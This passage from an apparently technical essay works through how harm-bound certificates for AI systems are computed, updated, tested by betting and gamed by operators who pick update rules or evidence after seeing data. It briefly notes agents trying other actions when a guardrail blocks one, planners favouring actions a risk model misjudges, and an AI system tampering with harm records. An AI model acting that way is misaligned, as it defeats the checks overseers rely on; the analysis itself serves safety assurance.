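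Plans can also respond to useful evidence. Suppose operators add the strong alarm from the earlier examples, which catches 90 percent of modelled harms, and they stop the system in time whenever the alarm sounds. The risk model then puts the probability of harm at 0.0001, and the plan-level bound is 0.0101. The bound can't go below 0.01, because an unmodelled hazard might never trigger the alarm.

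The calculation must also include the effects of stopping. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows why this matters for AI agents that use software tools. If a guardrail blocks one action, the agent may try something else, so it may not be possible to estimate the risk of running with the guardrail from records of agents that ran without it.

Ville's inequality gives a second guarantee that still holds. Under any one member, the updated probability of harm stays the same on average as data arrive. If *u* is the initial harm bound, each member therefore gives a probability of at most *u*/*c* that its own updated probability will ever reach a threshold *c*. For the certificate, this limit is 0.011/0.05, or about 22 percent, however many observations arrive.

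One member puts the whole unmodelled part on harm with the bits 000. Under this member, 000 has a probability of 0.134, and observing it raises the probability of harm to 0.076. After any other three-bit sequence, the probability of harm is 0.001. Under this member, then, the probability of harm has only a 13 percent chance of passing the 0.05 threshold. Other members can spread the unmodelled part over more of the longer sequences, but with ten bits the chance of passing 0.05 is no more than about 20 percent under any member's own probabilities.

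The recomputed harm bound passes 0.05 after every one of the eight possible sequences, because a different member gives the highest probability of harm each time. Ville's inequality does not limit this maximum, which can rise on average under every member. An operator who treats the 22 percent figure as the chance of revocation will badly underestimate that chance.

Betting can also test whether the credal set is right. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) links credal sets to bets by treating regulation as a check that a financial position is acceptable under every scenario in the set. Suppose every member of the set gives each new deployment at most a 0.011 probability of harm, whatever happened in earlier deployments. A regulator starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each deployment, spends a tenth of the current money on tickets that cost 1.1 cents each and pay $1 if harm occurs.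 If harm occurs, the money grows about tenfold, and otherwise it shrinks by a tenth.

Under every member of the credal set, this bet does not make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent. Two accidents in the first ten deployments would leave the regulator with about $43, which would be good evidence against the set. Random bits in the log would not affect the regulator's money, so a large gain is a much better reason to revoke a certificate than a dilated bound.

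### What different responses can still promise

The table compares several ways to handle the ten bits.

| Response | Harm bound after three bits | After ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| Certify the whole plan once | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Recompute by the generalized Bayes rule | 0.076 | 0.91 |
| Declare in advance that the bits do not count | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Make the bits independent of every hazard | 0.011 | 0.011 |
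| Use a density ratio set with k = 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Switch to Dempster's rule | 0.076 | 0.91 |
| Switch to the geometric rule | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Several of the numbers are the same, but the guarantees differ. Certifying the plan bounds the overall risk, but not the risk after a particular result. It also requires operators to keep to the plan, even if the updated bounds make them want to abandon it. The infra-Bayesian update described earlier helps an agent keep to its plan by tracking the value of outcomes that did not occur. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements this kind of worst-case planning for problems with finitely many possibilities.

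The generalized Bayes rule gives a bound for the particular deployment. If the credal set contains the true distribution, the true probability of harm given three observed bits is at most 0.076. Someone deciding whether to stand next to the machine may want exactly this bound. The drawback is that the certificate's issuers know they will have to revoke it.

Engineers can avoid that by listing beforehand which evidence will change the certificate. If only the strong alarm counts, the harm bound is 0.0102 after silence and 0.52 after an alarm, so the engineers revoke the certificate only after an alarm. The certificate then bounds the probability of harm across all deployments with the same alarm result, whatever else their logs contain. Ignoring random bits is reasonable, but excluding a temperature sensor just because nobody had studied its relation to harm would be dangerous. If someone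 later finds that an excluded reading predicts harm, the engineers need to issue a new certificate.

A stronger remedy is to model how the evidence depends on harm. If the engineers know how the hardware generates the bits, they can require the bits to be independent of harm under every member of the set, including harm from unmodelled hazards. The bound of 0.011 then holds after every sequence of bits, not just on average.

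Partial knowledge also helps. Suppose the engineers can establish only that, when an unmodelled hazard is present, each value of each bit has a probability of at most 0.6, whatever the earlier bits were. Each bit then multiplies the unmodelled part's weight relative to the risk model by at most 1.2, instead of 2. The harm bound is 0.018 after three bits and first exceeds 0.05 after the ninth.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues let engineers label tool errors as positively correlated, negatively correlated or independent when they have evidence of how the errors are related. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes a programming language that gives a separate name to each source of uncertainty without a known probability. Programmers can then combine independently specified sources in any order without the sources affecting each other. Labels like these could record that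 the random bits and the unmodelled hazards are separate, so that a later update does not treat them as linked.

A density ratio set keeps the bound steady without assuming anything about how the coin relates to unmodelled hazards, but it relies on the risk model being right about rare events. This is a serious weakness for AI systems that plan with a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The system may therefore choose the very actions that the risk model gets wrong.

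Switching to Dempster's rule doesn't change the interval, because for a contamination set it gives the same result as the generalized Bayes rule. The geometric rule gives exactly 0.001 after a single bit, whether that bit is 0 or 1. It keeps only the risk model and discards the whole allowance for unmodelled hazards, although a coin toss gives no reason to do so.

### Choosing the rule or the evidence afterwards

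A certificate becomes meaningless if its issuer can choose the update rule after seeing the data. Suppose an operator recomputes the harm bound by the generalized Bayes rule when the result stays below 0.05, and otherwise switches to the geometric rule. After three bits, the operator switches and reports 0.001. Under members that make all unmodelled hazards harmful, 1.1 percent of deployments injure someone, but the operator reports a risk of 0.1 percent for every deployment.

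Selecting evidence is just as harmful, even with a single precise prior. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.08, and a test has two equally likely results, one that lowers it to 0.04 and one that raises it to 0.12. An operator who reports the result only when it is favourable publishes 0.04 half the time and 0.08 the other half. The average published figure is 0.06, although harm occurs with probability 0.08.

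The effect grows with the number of tests. Suppose ten monitors each sound an alarm with probability 0.5 if harm is coming and 0.1 if it is not. Their errors are independent, and the initial probability of harm is 0.1. If five monitors sound and the other five stay silent, the probability of harm is about 95 percent. An operator who mentions only the five silent monitors can report a probability of 0.6 percent.

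These numbers come from applying Bayes' rule correctly to incomplete reports. The evidence is that the operator selected five silent monitors out of ten, and the mistake is to treat it as only "these five monitors were silent". We also had to consider what else a report could have contained when the fault-finding diagnostic could name either of two sound modules.

Stopping early is less of a problem. An operator may decide after each observation whether to collect more, as long as the final update uses everything observed. Under each distribution in the credal set, the updated probability of harm at the stopping point still averages to the original probability. Even so, an operator using a credal set can often keep the harm bound low by stopping before irrelevant data arrive, so the certificate should specify when data collection ends.

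### What a certificate has to state

A harm bound and a threshold are not enough for anyone else to recompute the bound. A certificate also needs:

1. *The harm and how people will detect it.* Bengio and colleagues warn that data cannot distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm" while the recording works properly. An AI system that can tamper with the records could exploit the difference.
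2. *The full credal set.* This includes the risk model, the allowance for errors and any limits on how unmodelled hazards relate to the evidence. The interval for harm alone does not determine the update.
3. *The kind of bound.* Readers need to know whether the threshold applies to a whole plan, to each possible result or to each action.
4. *The evidence that counts.* The certificate should list the possible results, who reports them, what happens when a result is missing and when data collection ends.
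5. *The updating rule.* It should cover evidence with lower probability zero, because natural extension and regular extension can give very different answers.
6. *The operating plan.* This includes what operators will do after each result, and how the system may respond when they intervene.
7. *The conditions for replacing the credal set.* A regulator could require a new set if the imaginary bettor's money reaches $20, for example.

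For the system with the strong alarm, the engineers could certify a harm bound of 0.0101 for the plan of running until the alarm sounds, relative to the contamination set with ε = 0.01. They would state that the random bits do not count as evidence and that the bound does not apply to deployments selected by their bits. Anyone could then check the calculation, and the third bit would not force the engineers to withdraw the certificate.
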